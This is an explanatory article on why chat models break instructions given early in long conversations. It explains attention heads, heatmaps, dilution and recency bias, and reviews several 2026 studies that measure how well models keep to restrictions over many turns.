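# Attention to recent turns and forgotten instructions in long conversations: what attention heatmaps can and cannot show

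## How does a language model read a long conversation, and what is an attention heatmap?

A large language model, the kind of program that chat assistants run on, continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece, picking one, appending it and repeating. Users often give an instruction early in a long conversation and expect the model to keep following it, but the model sometimes breaks it many messages later, even though the instruction is still in the text it is processing. A common explanation involves attention, the mechanism that carries information from one place in the text to another. On this account, the model attends mostly to the latest message and too little to the old instruction. People often cite a coloured grid called an attention heatmap as evidence.

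Suppose a user begins a conversation with "Do not name any brands," then moves on to other topics. About 4,000 tokens later (roughly 3,000 English words, since a token is a word or part of one), the user asks "Which phone should I buy?" and the model names one. The first message is a restriction, meaning an earlier instruction that limits what later answers may contain and that nobody has withdrawn. The natural answer to the phone question is a product name, but the question doesn't cancel the restriction. An answer about screen size, battery life and price would have satisfied both.

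### From a conversation to one sequence of tokens

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. The software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant or system) and some content. A template then turns the list into one sequence, according to *Chat templates* from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models. The template inserts marker tokens that show who wrote what. These markers can differ even between models built on the same base model. Of two chat models built on Mistral-7B, one marks where each user message starts and ends, while the other puts a speaker label before every message. For many models, the template also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's reply. Without it, the model may continue the user's message, because it only continues the sequence it receives.

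A turn is one message, from the user or from the model, though some papers count a question and its answer together as one turn. The system prompt is text placed before the first turn that sets rules for the whole conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the input in order: system prompt, first user message, first reply, and so on up to the newest user message, which the model must answer. OpenAI's software package for its open gpt-oss models adds a "developer" message that can hold instructions, and this message also goes into the same list of tokens. So a rule in a system prompt and a rule typed in turn 1, like the one about brands, reach the model in the same form. They differ only in their position, the markers around them, and any training the model had on those markers.

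By default, earlier turns stay in the input in full as the conversation grows, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, as long as they fit in the model's context window. That window holds up to a million tokens, depending on the model, and 4,000 tokens would fill less than half a percent of the largest. However, some chat interfaces can discard the oldest text first, and Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a feature that summarises a long conversation once it nears a set length. If either had removed "Do not name any brands", that would explain the lapse without reference to attention. The lapse is harder to explain when the instruction is still in the input word for word.

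The model could reprocess the whole sequence for every token it writes, but in practice the software stores intermediate results. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that to produce token 1,001, the model needs the same information from the earlier tokens that it needed for token 1,000. The software therefore keeps two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each attention head, and computes new ones only for the newest token. The result is the same apart from rounding. The computation needed for attention at each step then grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than to the square of the length as it would if everything were recomputed.

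This shortcut works because once the model has processed a token, later tokens don't change its representation. In the brand example, everything the model computes at the positions of "Do not name any brands" is fixed before the phone question appears. Later turns can still change how strongly new tokens draw on that instruction, and what else they draw on.

### One attention head, step by step

The component that does the drawing is the attention head. It belongs to the transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation and that chat models have inherited. At every stage the transformer holds one long vector of numbers for each token, the token's hidden state. From a hidden state the head computes three shorter vectors, multiplying by matrices that it acquired in training:

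- the query, which the head uses when this token is the one gathering information;
- the key, which the head compares with the queries of later tokens (and of the token itself);
- the value, which is what the token passes on when another token attends to it.

Suppose the model has reached the end of "Which phone should I buy?" and the marker that opens its reply, and is about to produce the first word of the answer. Call this position *t*. The head takes the query at *t* and forms its dot product with the key of every token *j* up to and including *t*: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key. The outcome is a logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative. A function called softmax converts the logits into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the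 total. The head's result is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,j}=1,\qquad o_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value vectors, $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the weight that token *t* gives to token *j*, and $o_t$ is the result. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance *d*, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the training signal nearly vanishes. Tokens after *t* get a logit of minus infinity and therefore a weight of exactly zero, so information flows only forward.

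The middle equation matters most for what follows because it makes the weights sum to 1, however long the conversation is. Suppose a head has only three tokens to attend to, "phone" with a logit of 2, "brands" with 1 and "the" with 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logit of "phone" rises to 3 and the others stay the same, the weight on "brands" drops from 0.24 to 0.11, although the match between the query and the key of "brands" has not changed. An attention weight is a share of a fixed total, so it can fall because another token's logit rose or because more tokens joined the sum (dilution).

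A stretch of text's attention share is the sum of a head's weights over the tokens in that stretch. The share lies between 0 and 1 and is specific to one head, in one layer, at one current token. Li and colleagues track it for the system prompt, and it can be calculated the same way for the restriction "Do not name any brands".

### From one head to a whole model

A transformer has many heads. The original had six layers in each of its two halves, with eight heads in each attention layer. Its hidden states were 512 numbers long, and each head's keys were 64. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each head has its own matrices, so it produces its own weights for the same text. One head may give most of its weight to the preceding token while another in the same layer gives most of its weight to the start of the conversation.

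*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the hidden state as a running sum. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its output to the current token's hidden state. A feed-forward layer then processes each token's hidden state separately, without moving information between tokens, and adds its output to the sum. The next layer starts from the new sum. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The reply contains a brand name if the model picks the tokens of one at some step.

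Elhage and colleagues also point out that where a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes. Queries and keys determine the source, while the value vector and a further matrix applied to the result determine the content. An attention weight shows only the source. In every layer after the first, a token's value vector comes from a hidden state that already includes material from earlier tokens. A weight on the word "phone" in a middle layer is therefore a weight on whatever that position has accumulated by then, which might include some trace of the rule about brands.

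### What a heatmap plots

An attention heatmap is a picture of attention weights. In the basic version, each row is an attending token, each column is a token it can attend to, and the colour of a cell shows the weight. The weights in each row add up to 1. The half of the grid above the diagonal is empty because no token attends to later ones. In the phone conversation, the row of interest is near the bottom, the restriction takes up a few columns at the far left, and the latest turn is at the right.

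Attention visualizations date back to the original transformer paper. Vaswani and colleagues included drawings of individual heads, several of which, in the fifth layer, linked the word "making" to "more difficult" later in the sentence. They suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) presented a tool with three views, which show a single head, the whole model, and the query and key behind a weight. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) includes code for drawing heatmaps. It says a reader might interpret large weights as the model selecting what is relevant, but cautions that this is only "an *intuition*".

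Those early drawings covered a single sentence. A conversation of 4,000 tokens gives a grid of 16 million cells for each head, and a model has hundreds or thousands of heads, too many for anyone to look through. Researchers therefore condense the weights before they draw a heatmap of a long conversation, and there is no standard way to do so. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied models that act step by step in games and simulated environments. They averaged all the heads in the final layer and grouped the tokens by role: system prompt, user, the model's earlier replies and its current one. They grouped the first three tokens separately because opening tokens often act as attention sinks, which receive much of the weight but contribute little content. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search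 Agents*, took the weights at the first token of each reasoning step, averaged them over layers and summed them within each past step. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) used the weights at the first token of the answer, kept the layers separate and divided each passage's total by its length.

Two correct heatmaps can give opposite impressions of which passage is more prominent if one sums attention over each passage's tokens and the other averages it. In an invented example, a six-token restriction has a total attention share of 0.03 and a 300-token earlier reply has 0.15. The reply looks five times as prominent as the restriction when the heatmap shows sums, but the restriction looks ten times as prominent as the reply when it shows averages per token.

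Drawing any attention heatmap requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide. Li and colleagues, for instance, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 kept following its system prompt, but measured attention in Llama 2 7B, which anyone can download.

### What people read off it

People who show a heatmap of a failed conversation usually point to bright cells over the recent turns and dark ones over the old instruction, and conclude that the model broke the instruction because it had stopped attending to it. Published papers contain similar inferences. Wan and colleagues write that attention to the system prompt falls as the context grows, "causing models to rely more heavily" on imitating the interaction history than on their instructions, though elsewhere they say only that the patterns are "associated with" poor behaviour.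 In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) averaged attention over layers in long synthetic dialogues and concluded that important information from early turns receives "negligible attention" and gets lost.

Zhang and colleagues reason in the same way that deleting old search results is relatively safe "because the model does not attend to it extensively". When they deleted the results, accuracy rose in most settings. But it fell by 4.8 percentage points for one large model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the GAIA benchmark, so generally low attention did not guarantee that a model could do without the text.

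*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains a forgotten instruction in terms of attention without measuring attention. In its example, which is close to the brand case, a user asks for every reply to begin with the letter "o". The model's first full answer opens with "ok", but the next two open with "Sports" and "Introducing". The paper attributes this to attention drifting away from the instruction and to the instruction getting lost among other text, but its evidence consists of scores for how well models complied and answered. It also blames standard attention for giving all tokens equal weight, although the softmax formula can give tokens different weights. Perhaps the intended point is that nothing in the formula gives instructions priority. The conversation in the example was only a few messages old, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause.

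The heatmap explanation of the phone answer contains two claims. The first is that attention has moved to recent turns, meaning that "Do not name any brands" gets a smaller share of attention, and the latest turns a larger one, than earlier in the conversation or in a comparable run where the model complied. The second is that this shift caused the lapse, so the model would have given its advice without a brand name if the restriction had kept its share and all else had stayed the same. Li and colleagues found that compliance and attention to the system prompt both decline over a conversation. They write that this shows "merely the co-occurrence" of the two, and they propose the causal link as a hypothesis.

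A heatmap gives direct evidence of whether attention moved, but much weaker evidence of why the model named a phone. A model that would have named one even if the question had come in the message right after the rule could produce the same heatmap.

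## Do models break earlier restrictions more often as a conversation grows?

Some models do, though the size of the effect varies widely. In experiments from 2026 that set one restriction and checked it later, average compliance stayed near 90% over twelve turns in one and fell by about a quarter over fifty turns in another. Many of the larger drops that people often quote come from experiments without a standing restriction.

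At least four different lapses go by the name of forgetting. In the phone conversation they would look like this:

- The model ignores a standing restriction. The user said "Do not name any brands", never took it back, and gets a brand name anyway.
- The model misjudges which of two conflicting instructions applies. The user says that brands are fine after all and the model still avoids them, or the user suggests lifting the rule, decides against it, and the model names one.
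- The model misses a fact. The user mentioned having small hands, and the model recommends a very large phone.
- The model puts a task together badly. The user gave a budget, a screen size and a minimum battery life in three separate messages, and the recommended phone meets only two of the three requirements.

The explanation based on attention heatmaps is about models ignoring earlier restrictions. Scores for the other lapses are useful for understanding long conversations, but they don't measure how often models break those restrictions.

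### Tasks spread over several turns

Probably the best-known result in this area comes from *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when a simulated user disclosed a task one piece at a time than when the same task arrived in one message. The researchers split the loss into two parts. Aptitude, roughly how well a model does in its best runs, fell a little, while unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs on the same task, rose a lot. Because the pieces all belonged to a single task, the 39% measures how much worse models do when they have to put a task together from pieces. It doesn't measure how often a model would break an earlier restriction, such as the rule about brands.

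The code for these experiments is public in Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts 414 of the tasks to test newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The tasks cover function calls, code, database queries and school mathematics. In one, a chef buys 4 bags of onions weighing 50 pounds each, at $1.50 a pound, and the model has to work out the total cost. Chen and colleagues ran every task in several versions and scored only the final answer. The accuracies below are averages over eight models and all four domains.

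| Version | What the user does | Correct answer | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | States the whole task at once | $300 | 91.73% |
| Original | Discloses the same task over several turns | $300 | 55.43% |
| Neutral | Also asks two clarifying questions about the number of bags | $300 | 51.00% |
| Revised | Also proposes 2 bags instead of 4, then accepts the change | $150 | 49.88% |
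| Retained | Also proposes 2 bags instead of 4, then rejects the change | $300 | 47.37% |

Spreading the task over several turns lowered performance by 36.30 percentage points, by far the largest loss, again because models had to assemble the task from its parts. The Revised and Retained versions test how models handle a conflict between an older and a newer instruction. Compared with the Original version, performance fell a further 5.55 points when a proposed change was accepted (Revised) and 8.06 points when it was rejected (Retained). A rejected proposal should make no difference, since the user still wants what they wanted before.

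However, the conflict explains only part of the 5.55- and 8.06-point drops. The clarifying questions in the Neutral version add the same number of user messages and lowered accuracy by 4.43 points, so the changes themselves account for only the remaining 1.12 and 3.63 points. But the conflict does harm even without a long conversation. When Chen and colleagues put the task, the proposal and the decision into a single message, accuracy was 5.74 points lower for an accepted change and 7.52 points lower for a rejected one than when the message stated only the task. The revised tasks were not much harder in themselves, since models solved 90.85% of them when the new value was in the task from the start.

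The wrong answers often contained material that no longer applied. Chen and colleagues examined new errors in ten models, meaning tasks that a model got right in the Original version but wrong after a decision. The rejected proposal appeared in 446 of 748 new errors after a rejection (59.63%), and the replaced requirement appeared in 201 of 649 new errors after an acceptance (30.97%). In one task, a worker earned $0.80 per job, and the user suggested $0.90 but then rejected it. GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 in its calculation. The errors involving rejected proposals fit the idea that recent text has too much influence, since a rejected proposal is newer than the requirement it would have replaced. But the model may also have been reusing figures from its own earlier replies. The check also included explanations and code comments, so it could count an answer that mentioned a rejected value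 without relying on it.

Code was a partial exception. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed at or above 85% in code in all four multi-turn versions, and Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational and agentic coding may be the reason. However, the only change they tested in code was renaming a function, which is a very simple change. Claude Sonnet 5 is also a recent model, but its code score fell from 88% in the Original version to 58% once the user had asked two clarifying questions. In database queries, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 94% in a single message to 43% over several turns.

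Chen and colleagues also lengthened the conversations in 372 of the tasks by repeating the clarifying exchange, or a proposal followed by a rejection, up to four times. In four open models, the largest with 26 billion parameters, accuracy started at 47.58% and fell to 39.45% after four rounds of clarification and to 26.81% after four rejected proposals. Both kinds of conversation had the same number of added user messages, so the content of those messages mattered as well as their number. The first rejected proposal accounted for 15.39 of the 20.77 points lost over four rejections.

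A model can also err by following a rule after the user has withdrawn it. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) distinguishes this error from the opposite one, in which a rule is still in force but no longer influences the answers. *StateWise* (2026) reports both errors in the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The model still applied a rule in 11% of its turns after the user had withdrawn it, counting only rules that an answer would be unlikely to satisfy by chance. If models simply lost track of old instructions, they should stop following withdrawn rules too.

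### Facts mentioned in passing

In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 model configurations on 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. GPT-5.5 did best overall but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. The "constraint memory" part, one of six in the benchmark, is closer to a test of facts than of standing restrictions.

In its main example, a user mentions in turn 2 that there is cat hair all over the couch. Some forty turns about skincare, television and yoga follow. The user then asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which can kill cats. An answer that lists any flower toxic to cats scores zero. GPT-5.5 scored highest on this part, with 71.2%. Grok 4.5, which came second overall, scored 48.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 19.2%.

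Nobody in that conversation told the model to avoid lilies. It has to notice the mention of a cat, recognize that this matters for a question about flowers, and correctly apply information about which flowers are toxic. Grok 4.5 took the cat into account and identified lilies as toxic, but recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. Better memory for early turns would not have fixed this error, which came from a lack of knowledge or thoroughness.

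Ye and colleagues write that such low-salience constraints "decay over multi-turn interactions". The scores for this part don't establish a rate of decay, because each one is an average over conversations of 26 to 60 turns. They also aren't failure rates for everyday use, because Ye and colleagues kept 34 of 64 candidate conversations, choosing partly for difficulty and for how well a conversation separated stronger models from weaker ones.

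Another part of the benchmark uses dozens of explicit rules. A user who wants an official notice bans six words, limits how often a certain character may appear, and requires the first and last paragraphs to have the same number of sentences, with small talk between these requests. A program checks the result. GPT-5.4 scored 87.4% and GPT-5.5 86.2%, and all 22 configurations did better here than on the facts mentioned in passing. The comparison is loose, because an answer here earns partial credit for the rules it follows, while a single toxic flower reduces the score to zero in the other part. But it suggests that in long conversations, models follow rules stated outright better than they follow hints. Because users revise some rules along the way, the scores don't separate ignored restrictions from conflicts between old and new rules.

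To choose what to test, Ye and colleagues reviewed real conversations from a large Chinese chatbot, then labelled a separate sample of 1,875. They found a substantive problem in 1,354 of these, and 643 of the problems matched one of the benchmark's six parts. Failure to carry out accumulated requirements was the most common of the six. This failure therefore occurs outside the laboratory, but the sample can't show how often it occurs in ordinary use, because it came from conversations that a filter had picked out as likely to contain problems.

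### One fixed restriction, checked later

Several studies from 2026 allow a more direct check on the decline in compliance that Li and colleagues reported in 2024. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) is the closest to the brand example. It uses conversations in which the user states one lasting rule, such as giving every answer in exactly three bullet points. The user then asks related questions that never repeat the rule but often invite the model to break it, for instance by calling for a long explanation. At turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, a second language model judged whether the answer both addressed the request and followed the rule.

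Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) used much longer conversations in *SEQUOR*, with 50 turns each. They collected rules from real chat logs, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and removed any that models tend to follow without being told, that fit only a few topics, or that judges disagreed on. In the simplest setting, a simulated user gives one rule in the first turn and then asks everyday questions, and a judge model scores every reply.

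Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested a single rule, "always answer in at most 5 sentences". After 5 to 15 turns on unrelated topics, the user asks for something that invites a long answer, such as the entire rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire. In the control version, the rule and a similar question come in the same message. The figures from *StateWise* are also relevant, but its rules change during the conversation and only those still in force count.

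| Study | Model | Early compliance | Later compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Yuan | Average of seven, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.9% at turn 3 | 90.0% at turn 12 |
| Canaverde and colleagues | Average of eleven | Baseline at turn 1 | 26% lower at turn 50 |
| Canaverde and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven | Baseline at turn 1 | Up to 12% lower at turn 50 |
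| Myung | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% in the same message | 89% after 5 to 15 turns |
| Myung | GPT-4o | 96% in the same message | 63% after 5 to 15 turns |
| Myung | GPT-4o mini | 93% in the same message | 24% after 5 to 15 turns |
| *StateWise* | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.7% at turn 1 | 65.3% at turn 8 |

The biggest declines are in small or old models, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies, although they also differ in their rules, their judges and how hard the later questions push the model to break the rule. None of them covers models as new as GPT-5.6 Luna, so there is no comparable measurement of how well the latest models follow one fixed restriction.

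The flat average in Zhu and Yuan's results hides one weak model. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures, and it was already at 64% by turn 3, so most of its trouble had little to do with length. Its score at turn 12 was 54%. The other six models scored between 88% and 100% at every depth. Each model gave only 25 answers per depth, which means that a single answer is worth four points, and most of the ups and downs amount to one or two answers. (54% is not a possible score out of 25, so that figure may contain an error.)

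Zhu and Yuan then tested the six better models further, up to turn 50, with rules about numbers, format and logic. By the percentages they report, 4 of 72 answers failed at turn 12, 3 at turn 30 and 7 at turn 50. This might be the start of a decline, but there are too few failures to tell. Five of the seven failures at turn 50 involved counting something within the answer, and these may be due more to the difficulty of counting while writing than to the age of the rule.

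For models with short context windows, some of the later failures behind the 26% drop that Canaverde and colleagues found may have happened because the rule was no longer in the input. The rule was in the first message, and their software dropped the oldest text when a conversation became too long for the window. The judge also rejected about one in nine answers that followed the rule, which lowers the scores in general but shouldn't produce a downward trend by itself.

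Another of their settings, in which the user replaces the rule with a new one every ten turns, largely avoids the problem with the window. At each replacement (turns 11, 21, 31 and 41), average compliance returned to about its first-turn level, then fell again. Since a model could follow a new rule about as well forty turns into a conversation as at the start, the total length of the conversation can't be the main obstacle. Compliance seems to depend more on how far back the rule is, or on what has happened since. It often fell more steeply after a replacement than after the first rule, perhaps because the old rules were still in the text and conflicted with the new one.

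Models complied less well when they had several rules to follow. When the user gave three rules at the start, the share of answers that satisfied all three fell by 38% over 50 turns. When the user added the rules one at a time, the share fell by 63%, partly because answers had to satisfy only one rule at first and all three later.

### Turn count or pressure?

Long conversations differ from short ones in more than length. Users ask for extra detail, push for improvements and change the subject, and any of these could lead a model to break a rule.

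Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested the number of turns separately from what the user asks for in them. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. In one condition, the model wrote its proposal in a single answer. In another, the user only told it to continue over six turns. In a third, the user asked for more over six turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component." A judge model scored how well the final proposal met the constraints, from 0 to 4.

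Average adherence was 3.77 for a single answer, 3.66 after six neutral turns and 3.45 after six turns of pressure. The small drop after neutral turns may only reflect a change of judge. Claude Opus 4.6 graded most of the runs, but GPT-5.4 graded the neutral runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet produced about a seventh of the runs, and GPT-5.4 scored it 0.81 points lower than Opus did where both judges graded the same work. This would lower the neutral average by about 0.12 points, which is roughly the whole difference. Pressure lowered adherence under both judges. Human raters found at least one violated constraint in 7.7% of proposals from single answers and 36.6% of those produced under pressure.

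Kruthof deliberately kept the conversations short, at six turns, to separate this kind of drift from forgetting. So the result doesn't rule out an effect of length over fifty turns. But it does mean that a drop between turn 1 and turn 6 is weak evidence for such an effect unless the experiment includes neutral turns for comparison.

Myung concludes that conversation length alone is not a dominant factor. Averaged over the models, compliance with the five-sentence limit was 40% in conversations of five turns, 15% at eight and 25% at eleven. Because these figures go up and down, the conclusion may well be right. But part of the article's support for it is a peak of 96% at ten turns, which matches the results for a different task, choosing the right tool. Compliance with the sentence limit never got above 40%. Pressure can't fully explain the failures either. The control version had a similarly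 tempting question and GPT-4o kept to the limit 96% of the time, so something about having other turns between the rule and the question made the difference.

### Can the model still state the rule it broke?

In most of the failures that researchers have checked, the model could still restate the rule it had broken. For each failed answer, Zhu and Yuan used a copy of the conversation to ask the model for the rule instead of an answer to the user's question. The model restated it correctly in 70 of 79 cases, or 27 of 32 without Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kruthof asked for the constraints after each of the first five turns, also in a separate copy so that the question couldn't serve as a reminder. Whenever the last of these replies was complete, it reproduced at least 80% of the brief correctly.

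Kruthof uses "knows but violates" for cases where a model restates the constraints correctly but its proposal still fails to respect at least one of them. The measured rate depends heavily on the judge. With Opus 4.6 grading, the rate under pressure ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 grading, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Opus rated 91% of the cases as stretching a constraint rather than clearly breaking it, although human raters found outright violations that the judge had missed.

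Small models may be different, at least when the rules keep changing. *StateWise* had Llama 3.1 8B write out the current state of the rules before every answer. The model's version matched the true state 0.3% of the time, and its compliance got worse.

A model that can recite "Do not name any brands" evidently still has access to the text, so "forgetting" is misleading. But it may have used that text very little when it answered the question about phones. A direct question about the rule produces different queries in the attention heads than a question about phones does, and possibly very different attention weights.

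## How could recent turns reduce the influence of an earlier restriction?

Each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the conversation, so later messages can lower the share that goes to an earlier restriction, such as "Do not name any brands", in two ways. In dilution, the added tokens take some of the total weight, which lowers the restriction's share even in a head that treats all tokens alike. In recency concentration, the head gives the latest turn more weight than its length alone would bring. The two effects predict different results when a researcher changes the length of a conversation or the position of a rule. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less influence, because later tokens can take in information from the restriction and pass it on.

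### Dilution

Suppose a head gives every token the same logit. With *n* tokens to attend to, each gets a weight of 1/*n*, and a passage of *P* tokens gets *P*/*n* of the attention. If the brand restriction is 10 tokens long, including the markers around it, its share is 2% when the conversation is 500 tokens long and 0.25% when the user asks about phones at 4,000 tokens.

Real heads give different tokens different logits. Let *D* be the range of logits for one query, meaning the highest minus the lowest. Every term in the softmax's denominator is at least as large as the exponential of the lowest logit. It follows that

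$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{s_i}}\le\frac{e^{s_j-s_{\min}}}{n}\le\frac{e^{D}}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{share of the restriction}\le\frac{P\,e^{D}}{n}$$

where $s_j$ is the logit of token *j*. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, uses this inequality to study how quickly a model's hidden states lose the trace of a prompt. If *D* stays fixed while the conversation grows, the ceiling falls in proportion to 1/*n*, and the restriction's share must eventually approach zero.

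How soon that happens depends on *D*. In Pythia-160m, a small open model with public training checkpoints, Xiang found a median range of about 2 before training. With that range, a 10-token restriction can get at most 1.8% of the attention at 4,000 tokens, even if its tokens have the highest logit and all the others have the lowest. After training, the median range was 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3. Since *e*¹⁷ is about 24 million, the ceiling for the same restriction would drop below 100% only after more than 240 million tokens. The inequality therefore puts no practical limit on the restriction's share in trained heads like these.

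In the brand example, an attention head can offset dilution with a fairly small logit lead. If the restriction's tokens have logits *x* higher than all the others, their share at 4,000 tokens is 10*e*ˣ / (10*e*ˣ + 3,990). A 2% share requires a lead of about 2.1. Each doubling of the conversation requires roughly another 0.7, so keeping the share at 2% in a conversation of a million tokens takes a lead of 7.6, which is still less than half the range in those trained layers. With a lead of 10, dilution hardly matters, since the share only falls from 99.8% at 500 tokens to 98.2% at 4,000.

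However, heads with a wide range of logits don't necessarily use it to protect restrictions. A single attention sink with a very high logit widens the range while taking weight away from everything else, and Xiang connects the large ranges in trained models with sinks. Some layers also seem to do little to offset dilution. In the first layer of the trained model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Xiang found that attention to the prompt fell roughly in proportion to 1/length, out to about 2,000 tokens. One proposed remedy, Scalable-Softmax, multiplies all logits by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, so any lead the restriction's logit has would grow as the conversation gets longer.

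### Telling dilution from recency concentration

Now suppose the phone question is 30 tokens long and its tokens have higher logits than the rest of the conversation, including the restriction. The same calculation gives the shares.

| Logit lead of the latest turn | Latest turn's share, 500 tokens | Latest turn's share, 4,000 tokens | Restriction's share, 500 tokens | Restriction's share, 4,000 tokens |
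|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.75% | 2% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 56% | 13% | 0.93% | 0.22% |
| 6 | 96% | 75% | 0.08% | 0.06% |

At 4,000 tokens, a logit lead of 3 gives the latest turn about 17 times the share it would have with equal logits, which would stand out on a heatmap. But the restriction's share only falls from 0.25% to 0.22%, because all the other tokens lose weight in proportion to what they had. The latest turn has to take about half of the total weight before the restriction's share halves. With a lead of 6, the latest turn takes 75% and the restriction's share falls to 0.06%.

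The table also shows what to expect if an experiment changes only the conversation's length, for instance by adding neutral text between the restriction and the phone question. If the latest turn has no lead, going from 500 to 4,000 tokens cuts the restriction's share of attention by a factor of eight. If the lead is 6, the share falls only from 0.08% to 0.06%, because the latest turn already had nearly all the attention at 500 tokens. So if a lack of attention causes the lapses and dilution is the reason for it, lapses should become much more common as the conversation grows, and deleting irrelevant text from the middle should help. If the reason is strong recency concentration, lapses should occur in short conversations as well, and deleting text should help little.

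A different experiment keeps the length at 4,000 tokens but moves the restriction into the same message as the phone question. Dilution alone would leave the restriction's share of attention at 0.25%, since it is still 10 of the 4,000 tokens. If the head gives every token in the latest message a lead of 6 in attention score, the restriction's share rises to about 20%.

Dilution does not explain one result from the previous section well. In the experiment by Canaverde and colleagues in which a user replaced the rule every ten turns, compliance returned to about its first-turn level with each new rule, even at turn 41. Under dilution, if all turns are equally long, a rule given in turn 1 loses 90% of its attention share by turn 10, while a rule given in turn 41 starts with a small share and loses only 18% of it by turn 50. Dilution would therefore predict that compliance with the later rule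 starts low and stays nearly flat. Instead, compliance started high and often fell more steeply than it had after the first rule. A preference for recent text could explain the recovery at each replacement. The steep falls are harder to interpret because the new rules may have conflicted with the old ones, and the comparison assumes that compliance depends on attention share.

### Where a preference for recent text could come from

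The logit lead of the latest turn can have two components, one that depends on the position of a token and one that depends on its content. Litman and Guo (2026), in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, treat the positional component as a prior, the distribution of attention that a head falls back on when the content gives it no reason to favour any token. In their formulation

$$\alpha_j\propto\pi_j\,e^{s_j}$$

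where $\pi_j$ is the prior for token *j* and $s_j$ is now the content score alone. Standard attention without any positional term has a uniform prior, which gives the *P*/*n* of pure dilution. A prior that favours nearby tokens gives recency concentration. Litman and Guo prove that a weight can differ from its prior by at most a factor of *e* raised to the range of the content scores, so a restriction that has little to do with the current query gets roughly what the prior gives it. If the lead of 6 in the table is entirely positional, the restriction needs a content lead of 3.5, rather than 2.1, to get back to 2% at 4,000 tokens.

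Position encodings, which make a transformer's attention depend on where tokens stand, are the most obvious source of such a prior. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two common kinds. One, used in a method called ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each logit in proportion to the token's distance. If the penalty were 0.001 per token (an invented value), the logits for a restriction 4,000 tokens back would fall by 4, which would divide its weight relative to the nearest tokens by about 55.

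Pythia and Qwen use the other kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE). It rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with their position, so their dot product depends on the distance between them. Different parts of each vector rotate at different speeds. Wu and colleagues analyse the slowest part, which turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. A query and a key that would point the same way at distance zero are 0.4 radians apart at a distance of 4,000 tokens. This lowers a logit of 5 to 4.6, a much smaller drop than the 4 logits above, and reduces the weight by about a third. The faster parts make many full turns over the same distance, so they can't produce a steady decline by themselves.

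ALiBi's penalty is fixed, so it favours nearby tokens even in an untrained model, but RoPE has no such effect before training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) measured how strongly the final hidden state depends on each input token in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B. The dependence was strong at the start and end of the text and weak in between. Removing RoPE left this pattern almost unchanged, because random queries and keys are just as random after a rotation. Chowdhury attributes the strong dependence at the end to each layer adding to a token's hidden state instead of replacing it, which lets the last token keep its own content.

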